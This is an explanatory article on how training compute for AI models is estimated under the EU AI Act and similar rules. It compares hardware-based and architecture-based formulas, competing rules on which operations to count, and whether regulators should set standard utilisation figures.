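# Standardised versus per-developer measurement of the compute used to train AI models

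## Why training compute is measured, and the two ways to do it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that count towards making an artificial intelligence model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. People often confuse FLOP, which measures the amount of work, with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures speed. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, can in theory reach about 989 trillion FLOP/s. One H100 running constantly at that speed would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, the amount above which the European Union's strictest rules for AI models normally apply. Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of chips for weeks or months.

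No meter in the data centre displays training compute, so someone has to calculate it. The calculation can start from the chips used and the hours they ran, or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The first method also needs a figure for how efficiently the chips worked. This figure can come from the developer's records for the particular site and training run (per-developer measurement), or a regulator can set one reference value for every developer in a category (standardised measurement).

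### Why laws use it as a trigger

A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts over a very large set of examples. Training takes more operations when the model is bigger or there are more examples. Training compute, the total number of operations, combines model size and amount of data into one figure, so a law can set one threshold instead of two. The European Commission gives this as the main advantage in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and adds that companies can estimate the figure fairly easily. It also concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

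There are also practical reasons to measure training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity, and that governments can restrict access to advanced chips in a way they cannot with ideas. A developer can also forecast a model's training compute before training ends, when nobody can yet test the finished model.

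The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market) must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the same notification that the model does not pose systemic risk.

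A lower figure helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission first proposed 10^22. Because the criterion is only indicative, a model that only transcribes speech stays outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold can fall under them if it is general enough. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, so an error in the original figure also changes the threshold for companies that modify the model.

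California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A US executive order of October 2023 had set the same threshold for federal reporting, with a separate threshold of 10^20 operations per second for large clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Treaty proposals remain at an early stage. Ansari describes one, by Ramiah and colleagues, in which the chips themselves would enforce caps on FLOP. Other proposals would limit the number of chips.

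Both European thresholds appear to be unchanged since they were first issued. In May 2026 the European Commission's page still offered the guidelines of 18 July 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but mainly to postpone duties for high-risk systems, and Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the obligations for general-purpose models kept their timetable. There is still considerable pressure to change the upper threshold, because the training compute of frontier systems has, according to Ansari, doubled about every six months, and a fixed threshold therefore covers more models each year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Erben, Negele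 and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission, propose regular reviews, and Ansari reports that they would raise the threshold to 10^26.

All of these rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari finds that this is true in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, and that none of them has an independent technical way to check that a figure is right or that a developer has declared every relevant run. The Commission does have some legal leverage, because providers' technical documentation must cover the computational resources they used, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce its demands for such documents. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists safety, security,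 outside evaluations, monitoring and copyright among their subjects, but does not list training compute.

### Calculating from chips and hours

The hardware-based estimate multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is training compute, N is the number of chips, and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak performance of each chip in FLOP/s, the theoretical maximum on its datasheet for a stated number format. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieved over the whole period. If a developer mixes types of chip, the European Commission tells it to use an average of H weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each stretch separately and adds up the results.

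Suppose that 4,000 H100 chips run for 75 days, which is 6.48 million seconds. At peak speed, the cluster could perform 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. At 40% utilisation it would perform 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's upper threshold of 10^25, and the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk. At 35% it would perform 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption would not apply.

No cluster comes close to 100% utilisation, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and a fault in one machine can halt the rest. Since U is an average over the running time L, a developer who includes the halts in L must also count them in U, which lowers it. Unlike U, the "GPU utilisation" on a typical monitoring screen normally gives the share of time in which the GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual type of chip for training) was doing anything at all. It can therefore read 100% while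 the chip works at a third of its peak.

Even the proper quantity has two versions. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation that the chip performs, including repeated ones. They differ mainly because of recomputation, in which a developer saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when needed. If the 40% in the example above is the MFU and the chips recompute everything they can, they perform about eight operations for every six that the model requires, and the HFU is 53%. Putting 53% into the formula would give 1.37 × 10^25 FLOP for the same model. The European guidelines leave recomputation out of the count, so MFU is the right choice under them, although the Commission's formula refers only to average GPU utilisation.

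### Calculating from parameters and data

The architecture-based estimate needs no information about chips. For a common type of language model the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, when the model computes an output, takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

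The shortcut fits dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. Using the total P for a mixture-of-experts model gives too high a result, because each token passes through only some of the parameters. The shortcut also ignores operations that grow with the context, the length of text that the model takes in at once. The Commission's footnote treats this omission as negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Practically any language model meets that condition, and the footnote appears to misstate it. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper on scaling laws the Commission cites for the formula, apply the one-twelfth test to the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside it. A model with a width of 10,000 reaches the limit at a context of 120,000 tokens.

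The two estimates are less independent than they look, because a developer usually calculates its MFU by working out the operations the model requires, from P and D or a fuller count, and dividing them by N × L × H. Anyone who has done this already has the architecture-based estimate and has little need for the hardware-based one. The hardware-based estimate is most useful when someone knows the chips and the hours but not the model, or wants to check a declared figure against the hardware used. In both cases, they still need a value for U.

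### One utilisation figure for everyone

An inspector can get the number of hardware units (N) from an inventory, the length of the run (L) from a clock and the peak performance of each unit (H) from a datasheet. Utilisation (U), the share of peak performance actually achieved, varies between developers and runs. A standardised measurement uses a single value of U for a whole category.

The Commission does this on a small scale in its own worked examples, without calling it a standard. It estimates the training compute of an image generator from 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The result is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23. The unrounded figure is above the indicative threshold for general-purpose models, but an assumed utilisation of 46% would have put it below. The Commission gives no reason for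 choosing 50%.

It then uses the same 50% for a language model of one billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The other formula, 6 × P × D, implies that the developer would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times the largest amount of data that the Commission gives for any other model on its list. Perhaps the chips ran far below 50%, or some of the hours went on work that the formula does not cover. Either way, a utilisation figure that looks moderate may have produced an estimate several times higher than the compute that the model's own training required. The error would matter less here than for the image generator, because even a quarter of the estimate is above 10^23.

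The European Commission lets providers choose any method, without requiring the 50% or any other common value, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate within an overall margin of 30% of the reported estimate. It expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. If N, L and H are exact, U can account for the whole margin, so a developer who assumes 50% stays within it as long as the true value is between 35% and 65%.

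If two developers each used exactly 10^25 FLOP for a training run, one could report 7.7 × 10^24 and the other 1.43 × 10^25, and both would be within the margin of error but on opposite sides of the threshold. The EU has a common margin of error but no common standard for measurement. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, contrasts this kind of situation with financial accounting, where shared rules let outsiders compare companies. Erben and colleagues also see a need for standardised methods of estimating training compute.

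A single utilisation figure would remove part of the discretion. Two developers with the same chips and the same hours would always report the same number, and a regulator could check it without seeing the model or the training logs. However, the number would be predictably too low for a developer who runs its chips well and too high for one who runs them badly. Whether a single figure is worth this error depends on how much utilisation varies within a category, how many models are close enough to a threshold for the error to change their treatment, and how much it would cost to measure each developer instead.

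## Deciding which operations count

A log of chip-hours covers all the work the chips did. In one month, the same chips may train a model that the developer intends to release, generate training text for it, test it, and run unsuccessful experiments. Legal definitions of training compute usually include only some of this work. A regulator therefore has to decide which operations count before choosing a utilisation figure, because that decision determines which hours go into the formula and what the figure has to measure.

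The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute, so the same log of chip-hours can yield two correct figures for one model. For the general-purpose threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only the compute that contributes directly to updates of the model's parameters. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it counts the cumulative amount, which as a general rule means all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

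### Four sets of counting rules

Both definitions leave doubtful cases. The Commission settles several of them in the annex to its guidelines, and three other groups have proposed rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, a 2024 brief from an association of large AI developers, would leave out work that does not end up in the final model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose instead that developers count all the compute they use on the way to the final system. The main exemptions would be open resources that the developer obtained for free and work that serves only to reduce risks to society.

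The most detailed scheme comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) that also proposed raising the upper threshold. The scheme counts everything by default. In doubtful cases, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state.

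Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. For each move, searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the result took about 10^11. They count the search because it produced examples suited to the network at that moment, which would have been much less useful for training another. A regulator who counted only the parameter updates would record about one five-hundredth of the compute.

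On the main points of dispute, the four would instruct a developer as follows:

| | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Exclude | Unclear | Exclude | Count |
| Generating synthetic data | Count unless public | Exclude if reusable | No rule | Count unless free and open |
| Discarded experiments | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | Count |
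| Training a separate teacher model | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude, by implication | Count unless free and open |
| Number format | Count all formats equally | Count all formats equally | Count all formats equally | No rule |
| Sparse models | No explicit rule | Count active parameters only | No explicit rule | Count even multiplications by zero |

### Recomputation

The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputation because it does not make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues reply that such exclusions let developers hide substantial parts of their work. The test that Erben and colleagues propose can be read as either counting or excluding recomputation. The recomputed results feed into parameter updates and depend on the model's current state, which favours counting the operations, but the paper's hardware formula uses model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which excludes repeated operations.

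Suppose a developer declares 10^25 FLOP for a training run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, and recomputation accounts for the whole difference. That is a lot of recomputation, since repeating every forward pass once would bring the total to only 1.33 × 10^25. If the chips could have performed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the same hours at peak speed, model FLOP utilisation (MFU) was 40% and hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) was 60%.

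Under the Commission's rule the declaration is correct, and the model, at exactly 10^25, falls just outside the presumption of systemic risk. A regulator that assumed a standard utilisation of 60% would calculate 1.5 × 10^25 and wrongly apply the presumption. If the law followed Casper and colleagues, 60% would be the right standard, and a 40% standard would miss a third of the compute. Both errors exceed the Commission's 30% margin, which extends only down to 1.05 × 10^25 for an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 and only up to 1.3 × 10^25 for an estimate of 10^25.

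Averaging would not fix this. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, and would compare the geometric mean of the two with the threshold. That makes sense when the estimates differ through random error. In this example, a hardware-based estimate that used HFU would pull the mean to 1.22 × 10^25, which is wrong under all four sets of rules. A standard therefore has to specify MFU or HFU, and the measurements behind it have to be of the same kind. Converting one into the other requires knowing how much each developer recomputed.

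### Synthetic data and discarded experiments

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes generating it in cumulative compute, so the Commission counts the forward passes that produced the data, unless the data is publicly accessible. Developers must also count rejected samples. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must include the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

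Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, just as nobody counts the effort behind text written by people. They add that an auditor can hardly tell which model produced a dataset, and that a developer who generates data should not fare worse than one who buys it. They concede that the recital supports counting this compute.

Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. In a 2025 essay with policy writers from Google DeepMind, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that generating it for the model phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of the model's pre-training compute (pre-training is the long first phase, on general data). Epoch AI called this a relatively extreme case. GPT-4o, a separate and stronger model, produced the data, so a log of the chips that trained phi-4 would not normally include this compute.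 Casper and colleagues propose that developers estimate the compute behind such purchases from the market price of compute.

There is more agreement about discarded experiments. The Commission leaves out exploratory research because it improves the model only through lessons that humans learn, and Erben and colleagues regard abandoned versions as a contribution to the field in general. Casper and colleagues would count abandoned versions, though they consider basic research a grey area.

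Under the Commission's rules for synthetic data and experiments, the compute used to generate rejected samples counts if the developer trained on the rest of the batch, but none of the compute counts if the whole attempt to generate data failed. The chips do the same work in both cases, and only the developer's records can show which one occurred.

Sources also disagree about whether to count compute used for safety work. The Commission excludes purely diagnostic work such as evaluations but includes anything that updates the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues would also exempt some training, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can show an auditor that it adds no capability. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is often hard to distinguish from training that makes a model more capable.

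### Teachers, auxiliary models and combined models

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", usually a larger one. Counting the teacher's training compute can multiply the student's total. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model trained with 3% of the compute used for its teacher, BERT. Including BERT's compute would make DistilBERT's total about 34 times as high.

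Casper and colleagues regard leaving out the compute used to train a teacher model as the most important loophole to close. Their example is the widely quoted $6 million budget of DeepSeek-V3, which omits the training of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model from which the developer partly distilled V3. They say the Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models. The final annex excludes the compute used to train teacher models and auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It does not exempt the compute used to run a teacher to produce outputs for the student, which appears to count under the general rule.

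Erben and colleagues count the compute used to run a finished teacher model, but not the compute used to train it. They count both if two models train each other. The Frontier Model Forum treats several models as one only if the developer trained them together at least in part, which would exclude a separate teacher.

Developers can also build a model by combining finished ones, in which case a log of the final run would record almost none of the earlier compute. For example, a developer might join ten models that each needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission would add up the compute used to train all the parameters, and the total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU's upper threshold. Erben and colleagues, who discuss a larger version of this example, would count only the constituent with the most compute, which gives 2 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold. They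 reason that the combined model mostly draws on abilities that its parts already had, but they recognise that developers could hide compute this way.

### Number format and sparse models

Chips perform more operations per second in shorter number formats, such as 8-bit instead of 16-bit. The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues all count every operation as one, whatever its format, so the format matters only for the peak performance used in the hardware formula. Erben and colleagues justify this by saying that a model trained with the same number of operations in a longer format performs only marginally better.

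They depart from this principle once, for BitNet, a design that replaces multiplications with much simpler operations. They suggest that the six in 6 × P × D could fall to 0.16 for BitNet, based on the energy that the operations consume. Energy per operation does not show how many operations were performed, so a regulator who counts all formats equally should not use the lower figure.

Sparse models leave some of their parameters unused or set them to zero. The hardware does no work for the idle parts of a mixture-of-experts model, so a hardware-based estimate needs no adjustment for them. Sources disagree about parameters set to zero. If the chip multiplies by zero anyway, Casper and colleagues count the operation, because the hardware carried it out and developers often use sparsity to improve performance. Erben and colleagues count only operations on nonzero parameters.

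### The 20% rule

Recording all these items would be laborious. Erben and colleagues therefore propose letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of total training compute. Developers would certify that these techniques stay below the limit, and the authority could still demand a full count of any technique it found concerning.

They based the 20% figure on measurement error. For 23 models they compared hardware-based with architecture-based estimates and found an average difference of a factor of 1.4. The geometric mean of two estimates that far apart differs from each by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, and they rounded the 18% up to 20%. In their view, anything smaller is indistinguishable from measurement error, and thresholds set on a scale of factors of ten can tolerate the omission.

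But leaving out operations always lowers an estimate, whereas noise can push it either way. If a model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 19% of it in minor techniques, leaving those out would reduce the total to 9.7 × 10^24, and the EU presumption would not apply. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter here than the study for the JRC, and accepts only approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

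A small share of the compute can also make a large difference to what a model can do. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, which it believes is the same model with further training in reasoning. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77% with this training and more computation per answer. For this reason, Erben and colleagues let the authority ask developers to count techniques below the limit.

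### What a hardware standard can measure

Erben and colleagues point out that hardware measurements cannot separate different kinds of work on the same chip. A developer could run counted and uncounted work on separate machines, but exchanging data between them might take extra time. An inspector observing from outside is unlikely to be able to tell the two kinds of work apart. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect it would be difficult to identify types of work from signs such as power consumption if the operator is a state intent on deception.

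A hardware standard can therefore be used with a definition that covers all the work on a known set of chips, taking HFU as the utilisation figure. It can also be used with a definition that covers a single training run and excludes recomputation, taking MFU instead, provided that nothing else ran on the chips during the run and someone recorded when it began and ended. The Commission's definition for the 10^23 threshold comes close to this second definition.

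Its cumulative definition for the 10^25 threshold requires much more. The developer has to show which jobs generated private training data, which ran a teacher, and which were tests or failed experiments. It must also add compute used on other companies' chips or for earlier models. To do this, the developer needs a record of each training phase. A standard could still convert the hours of each phase into FLOP, but it would need more than one utilisation figure, because chips run at lower utilisation when generating text than when training.

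Erben and colleagues conclude that a definition should avoid excluding particular techniques, although their own test excludes several. A simple, inclusive rule is easier to check and gives developers less reason to relabel their work or design their training around an exemption.

The objection to a broad count is that it includes work that adds nothing to the model. If two developers trained identical models, the one whose chips had less memory would recompute more and so report a higher total. Failed experiments would also bring a developer closer to the threshold. The regulator could raise the threshold to offset the average amount of such work, but differences between developers would remain. But excluding this work does not produce an accurate measure of capability either, because, as Epoch AI stresses, even the operations that everyone counts contribute unequally.

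How much the choice of operations matters depends on what happens to models above the threshold. If exceeding it only leads to a closer look, an inclusive count will put some developers through an unnecessary examination, which seems acceptable in exchange for a rule that inspectors can check. If exceeding it automatically triggers expensive duties, developers should be able to deduct excluded work, as long as they can produce records of the phases in which it took place.

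## Building one hardware standard for a category of developers

In a study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based estimate as the main method for regulators. They argue that it is simple, because it only multiplies a few quantities that large developers already track, and that it works for any training technique. It also protects trade secrets, because a developer that counts from chips and hours does not have to disclose the model's architecture or the size of its dataset, as it would if it counted from parameters and data. These are the views of outside experts, which the JRC and the Commission do not necessarily share.

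The recommended formula uses the utilisation that the developer achieved and can document, not a default value. With a common default, developers would not have to reveal their utilisation, which may also be confidential, but someone would have to choose the figure. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, its guide to filling gaps in its database of AI models, recommends counting operations from the architecture over estimating from hardware, because hardware estimates typically depend on an assumed utilisation. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI works from public information, whereas a regulator can demand records.

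### The peak figure and the reference chip

A standard needs to specify a peak speed for each type of chip, because referring developers to the datasheet is not precise enough. Datasheets list a different peak for each number format, and Nvidia also lists figures twice as high for models in which half the parameters are zero in a fixed pattern. People also round the figures even when the format is clear. The Commission uses 300 trillion FLOP/s for the A100, while Nvidia's datasheet gives 312 trillion. A regulator can avoid these differences by publishing its own table of peak speeds.

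That table is all the formula requires. A reference chip becomes useful when a rule limits or compares clusters that contain different chips, and the usual choice is the H100. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, or a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 15,824. TPP is the measure of chip speed in US export controls:

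TPP = 2 × M × b

M is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, not counting any gain from skipping zeros, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. The formula has a two because each multiply-accumulate consists of two operations, a multiplication followed by an addition. Peak figures in datasheets usually count it as two as well, according to Epoch AI's 2022 guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

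The Commission's figure for an A100 is 300 trillion FLOP/s, or 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. In a 16-bit format, this gives a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. Dividing by the H100's TPP of 15,824 gives 0.3033, so 200,000 A100-hours count as about 60,700 H100-equivalent hours.

The H100 has almost the same TPP in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, because it runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long. This makes TPP convenient for ranking chips but awkward for counting operations, because a regulator has to know which format was used and divide TPP by its bit length.

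Epoch AI's data on chip sales defines the H100-equivalent differently from the draft treaty, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses this definition to put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The two definitions agree for chips that run twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit. A chip that has half the H100's 16-bit speed and is no faster in 8-bit counts as 0.5 under the draft treaty and 0.25 in Epoch AI's data. A rule that uses the unit should therefore state the number format.

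Neither definition accounts for memory. The H100 and H200 have the same peak speed, and IFP, a US think tank, notes that both exceed the export-control threshold for TPP almost tenfold. The H200 has more and faster memory, so it finishes some work sooner, yet each chip counts as one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues accept this omission because they consider operations per second the most important property of a chip. Epoch AI has since published an index for inference (running a finished model) that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

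### The number format

Erben and colleagues report that an 8-bit format typically doubles a chip's peak speed. Using the 8-bit peak therefore raises the calculated compute for the 4,000 H100s running for 75 days at 40% utilisation from 1.03 × 10^25 to 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

However, a developer who switches to 8-bit arithmetic will rarely double its output, because a chip that calculates faster still has to wait for memory and for other chips. Suppose one step of training takes 10 seconds in 16-bit. At peak speed the arithmetic would need 4 seconds, and the chips spend the other 6 waiting, so utilisation is 40%. In 8-bit the arithmetic needs 2 seconds, so if the waiting stays the same, the step takes 8 seconds. Utilisation drops to 25% of a peak that is twice as high. The cluster now performs 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP in 75 days, a quarter more than before. A regulator that applied a default utilisation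 of 40% would overstate this total by 60% if it used the 8-bit peak and understate it by 20% if it used the 16-bit peak.

A slow network makes the discrepancy larger. If the chips wait 12 seconds per step instead of 6, utilisation is 25% in 16-bit and 14% in 8-bit, so applying a default utilisation of 40% to the 8-bit peak overstates the compute by a factor of 2.8. These examples somewhat exaggerate the discrepancy, because shorter numbers also reduce the network traffic that causes the waiting.

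So a default utilisation only makes sense with the peak it applies to. A regulator could avoid the problem by publishing the product of the two, an effective speed per chip. In the first example, this would be 396 trillion FLOP/s for an H100 that trains in 16-bit and 495 trillion FLOP/s for one that trains in 8-bit.

The developer would still have to declare its number format, and many runs mix several. Erben and colleagues suggest looking only at the format of the matrix multiplications, because the other operations hardly affect the total. When jobs in different formats share a chip, they would use the chip's peak speed for the shortest format, and they accept that this may overstate the compute. With a default calibrated on 16-bit runs, the result can be up to twice the correct figure.

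Scher and colleagues also err on the high side, but in how they count operations. Their treaty defines training compute as the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If a developer performs 10^24 operations in 8-bit, all 10^24 therefore count, even though the 16-bit equivalent is lower.

### The default utilisation

Researchers have used default utilisation rates for years. In their 2022 guide, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, but said they were unsure which rate was best. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used 30% for most models whose utilisation the researchers could not work out. Epoch AI now gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed training runs, and estimates missing values from comparable models of the same period. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60%.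 For one well-documented case, Llama 3.1, *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses the 38–43% that Meta reported for training on H100s.

A regulator cannot simply adopt one of these values, because researchers can tolerate much larger errors. Epoch AI rates an estimate with an assumed utilisation as "confident", a category that allows for a factor of three in either direction. The Commission allows 30%. If the other quantities are exact, a default of 40% stays within the Commission's margin as long as the true utilisation is between 28% and 52%, which covers all of Epoch AI's typical range. A default of 30% or 50% would not cover it. No single value covers Erben and colleagues' range, since a default high enough for a developer at 60% would be too high for anyone below 32%. A regulator who accepts this wider range needs at least two categories.

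A default can be fitted to data. For each of 119 models, *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) compares the chip-hours that the developer reported with the chip-hours that the training would have taken at peak speed. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an estimate of utilisation. If a model would have needed 100,000 chip-hours at peak speed and took 250,000, the ratio is 40%. The paper treats ratios above 100% or below 10% as anomalies, which arise, for example, when the FLOP figure includes the training of a base model but the reported hours cover only its later fine-tuning.

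The method takes few resources, but a regulator should check the source of the FLOP figures in Epoch AI's database, because some are themselves hardware-based estimates. If Epoch AI multiplied a model's chip-hours by an assumed 30% utilisation, dividing by the same chip-hours will return 30%, whatever the run's actual utilisation was. Only models with an independent count of operations belong in the sample. Direct evidence of utilisation is even scarcer. When Epoch AI analysed why training compute had grown, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. These samples also consist of developers who chose to publish details, and others may run their chips quite differently.

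### Where a category ends

With more categories, each default fits the developers it covers more closely but rests on less data. Three chip generations, three sizes of run and three types of training make 27 categories, which is more than the 22 models for which Epoch AI had utilisation estimates. A regulator starting from public data could justify perhaps two or three categories.

Chip generation is the easiest boundary to check, because an inspector can find it in the inventory. It also makes technical sense, because when a new generation's arithmetic speeds up more than its memory or network, its chips spend a larger share of their time waiting for data.

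Clusters that mix chip generations need their own rule. If a developer gives an H100 and an A100 equal shares of the work, the H100 must wait for the A100. Together they reach at most 600 of their combined 1,289 trillion FLOP/s, or 47%, before any other loss. The Commission's weighted average gives the right combined peak for such a cluster, but a default fitted to uniform clusters would be too high for it. Developers can avoid much of this loss by giving the faster chips more work, so the rule should probably let them show that they did.

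Hardware failures are a weaker reason than one might expect to treat large training runs differently from small ones. Erben and colleagues say that a cluster of 100,000 chips suffers a failure about every 30 minutes, but failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%. Communication between chips is a better reason. However, any size limit would make the default utilisation change abruptly at that point. If the default were 40% up to 10,000 chips and 35% above, a developer with 10,000 chips could lower its declared compute by an eighth by adding one more.

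The type of training probably makes the largest difference, since phases that generate text have lower utilisation. Categories based on training type would also be the hardest to enforce, because the regulator would again depend on the developer's records of each phase.

### Four degrees of standardisation

The choices so far allow four degrees of standardisation. The table applies each to the 4,000 H100s that run for 75 days, using the 16-bit peak.

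| Degree | Utilisation | Result (FLOP) | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity | 100% | 2.56 × 10^25 | Number and type of chips, hours, table of peak speeds |
| One default for all | 50%, as in the Commission's examples | 1.28 × 10^25 | The same, plus a sample of runs of every kind |
| Default per category | 30%, as Sevilla and colleagues suggest for language models | 7.7 × 10^24 | The same, plus a sample for each category and proof of the run's category |
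| Measured utilisation | 38–43%, as for Llama 3.1 | 9.7 × 10^24 to 1.10 × 10^25 | Logs or chip counters from the run itself |

The same cluster is above the EU's upper threshold at the first two degrees, below it at the third, and could be on either side at the fourth. The third result is the lowest only because the 30% figure dates from 2022, which shows how quickly a default can go out of date. A category default is more accurate than a general one only if it is based on a current figure.

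Raw capacity works well as a screen, but it is the wrong choice for estimating how much compute a developer used. An H100 at full speed in 16-bit needs about 2.8 million hours for 10^25 FLOP, so a 16-bit run that took fewer H100-hours cannot have exceeded that threshold, however well the developer managed its chips. For 4,000 chips, this clears every run shorter than 29 days, or half that if the developer trained in 8-bit. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) used raw capacity to calculate how long academics would need to train various models, but called the assumption of full utilisation unrealistic and turned to experiments instead.

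Measured utilisation can still be a standard if everyone measures it in the same way. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) presents one candidate as an estimator of MFU. It combines the clock speed of Nvidia's chips with a counter on them that records how busy the matrix multiplication circuits are. The figure does not depend on the number format, and operators can collect it without changing the training software. However, the counter also registers recomputation, so a regulator who excludes recomputation would have to correct the figure.

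### How close existing rules come

The Commission's two hardware examples both assume 50% utilisation, which is the closest an EU document comes to a single default. Sevilla and colleagues recommended 40% for models other than language models. At that rate, the image generator's 200,000 A100-hours would give 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 1.08 × 10^23, putting the model below the indicative threshold of 10^23.

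The choice matters less for the language model, with its 370,000 H100-hours and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, because utilisation would have to be below 8% for its training compute to fall under 10^23 FLOP. The Commission used both examples to justify where it set that threshold.

Other rules and proposals avoid the utilisation figure by limiting a cluster's speed instead of the work it does. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, applied to clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and, according to Ansari, networking above 100 gigabits per second. Ansari doesn't mention a number format, but the number of chips needed to reach the limit depends on it. 10^20 operations per second correspond to about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit and about 51,000 in 8-bit. xAI's Memphis cluster had 100,000 H100s in July 2024 and was, according to Erben and colleagues, the first site to reach that number. Its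 peak speed would have been 1% below the limit in 16-bit and almost twice the limit in 8-bit.

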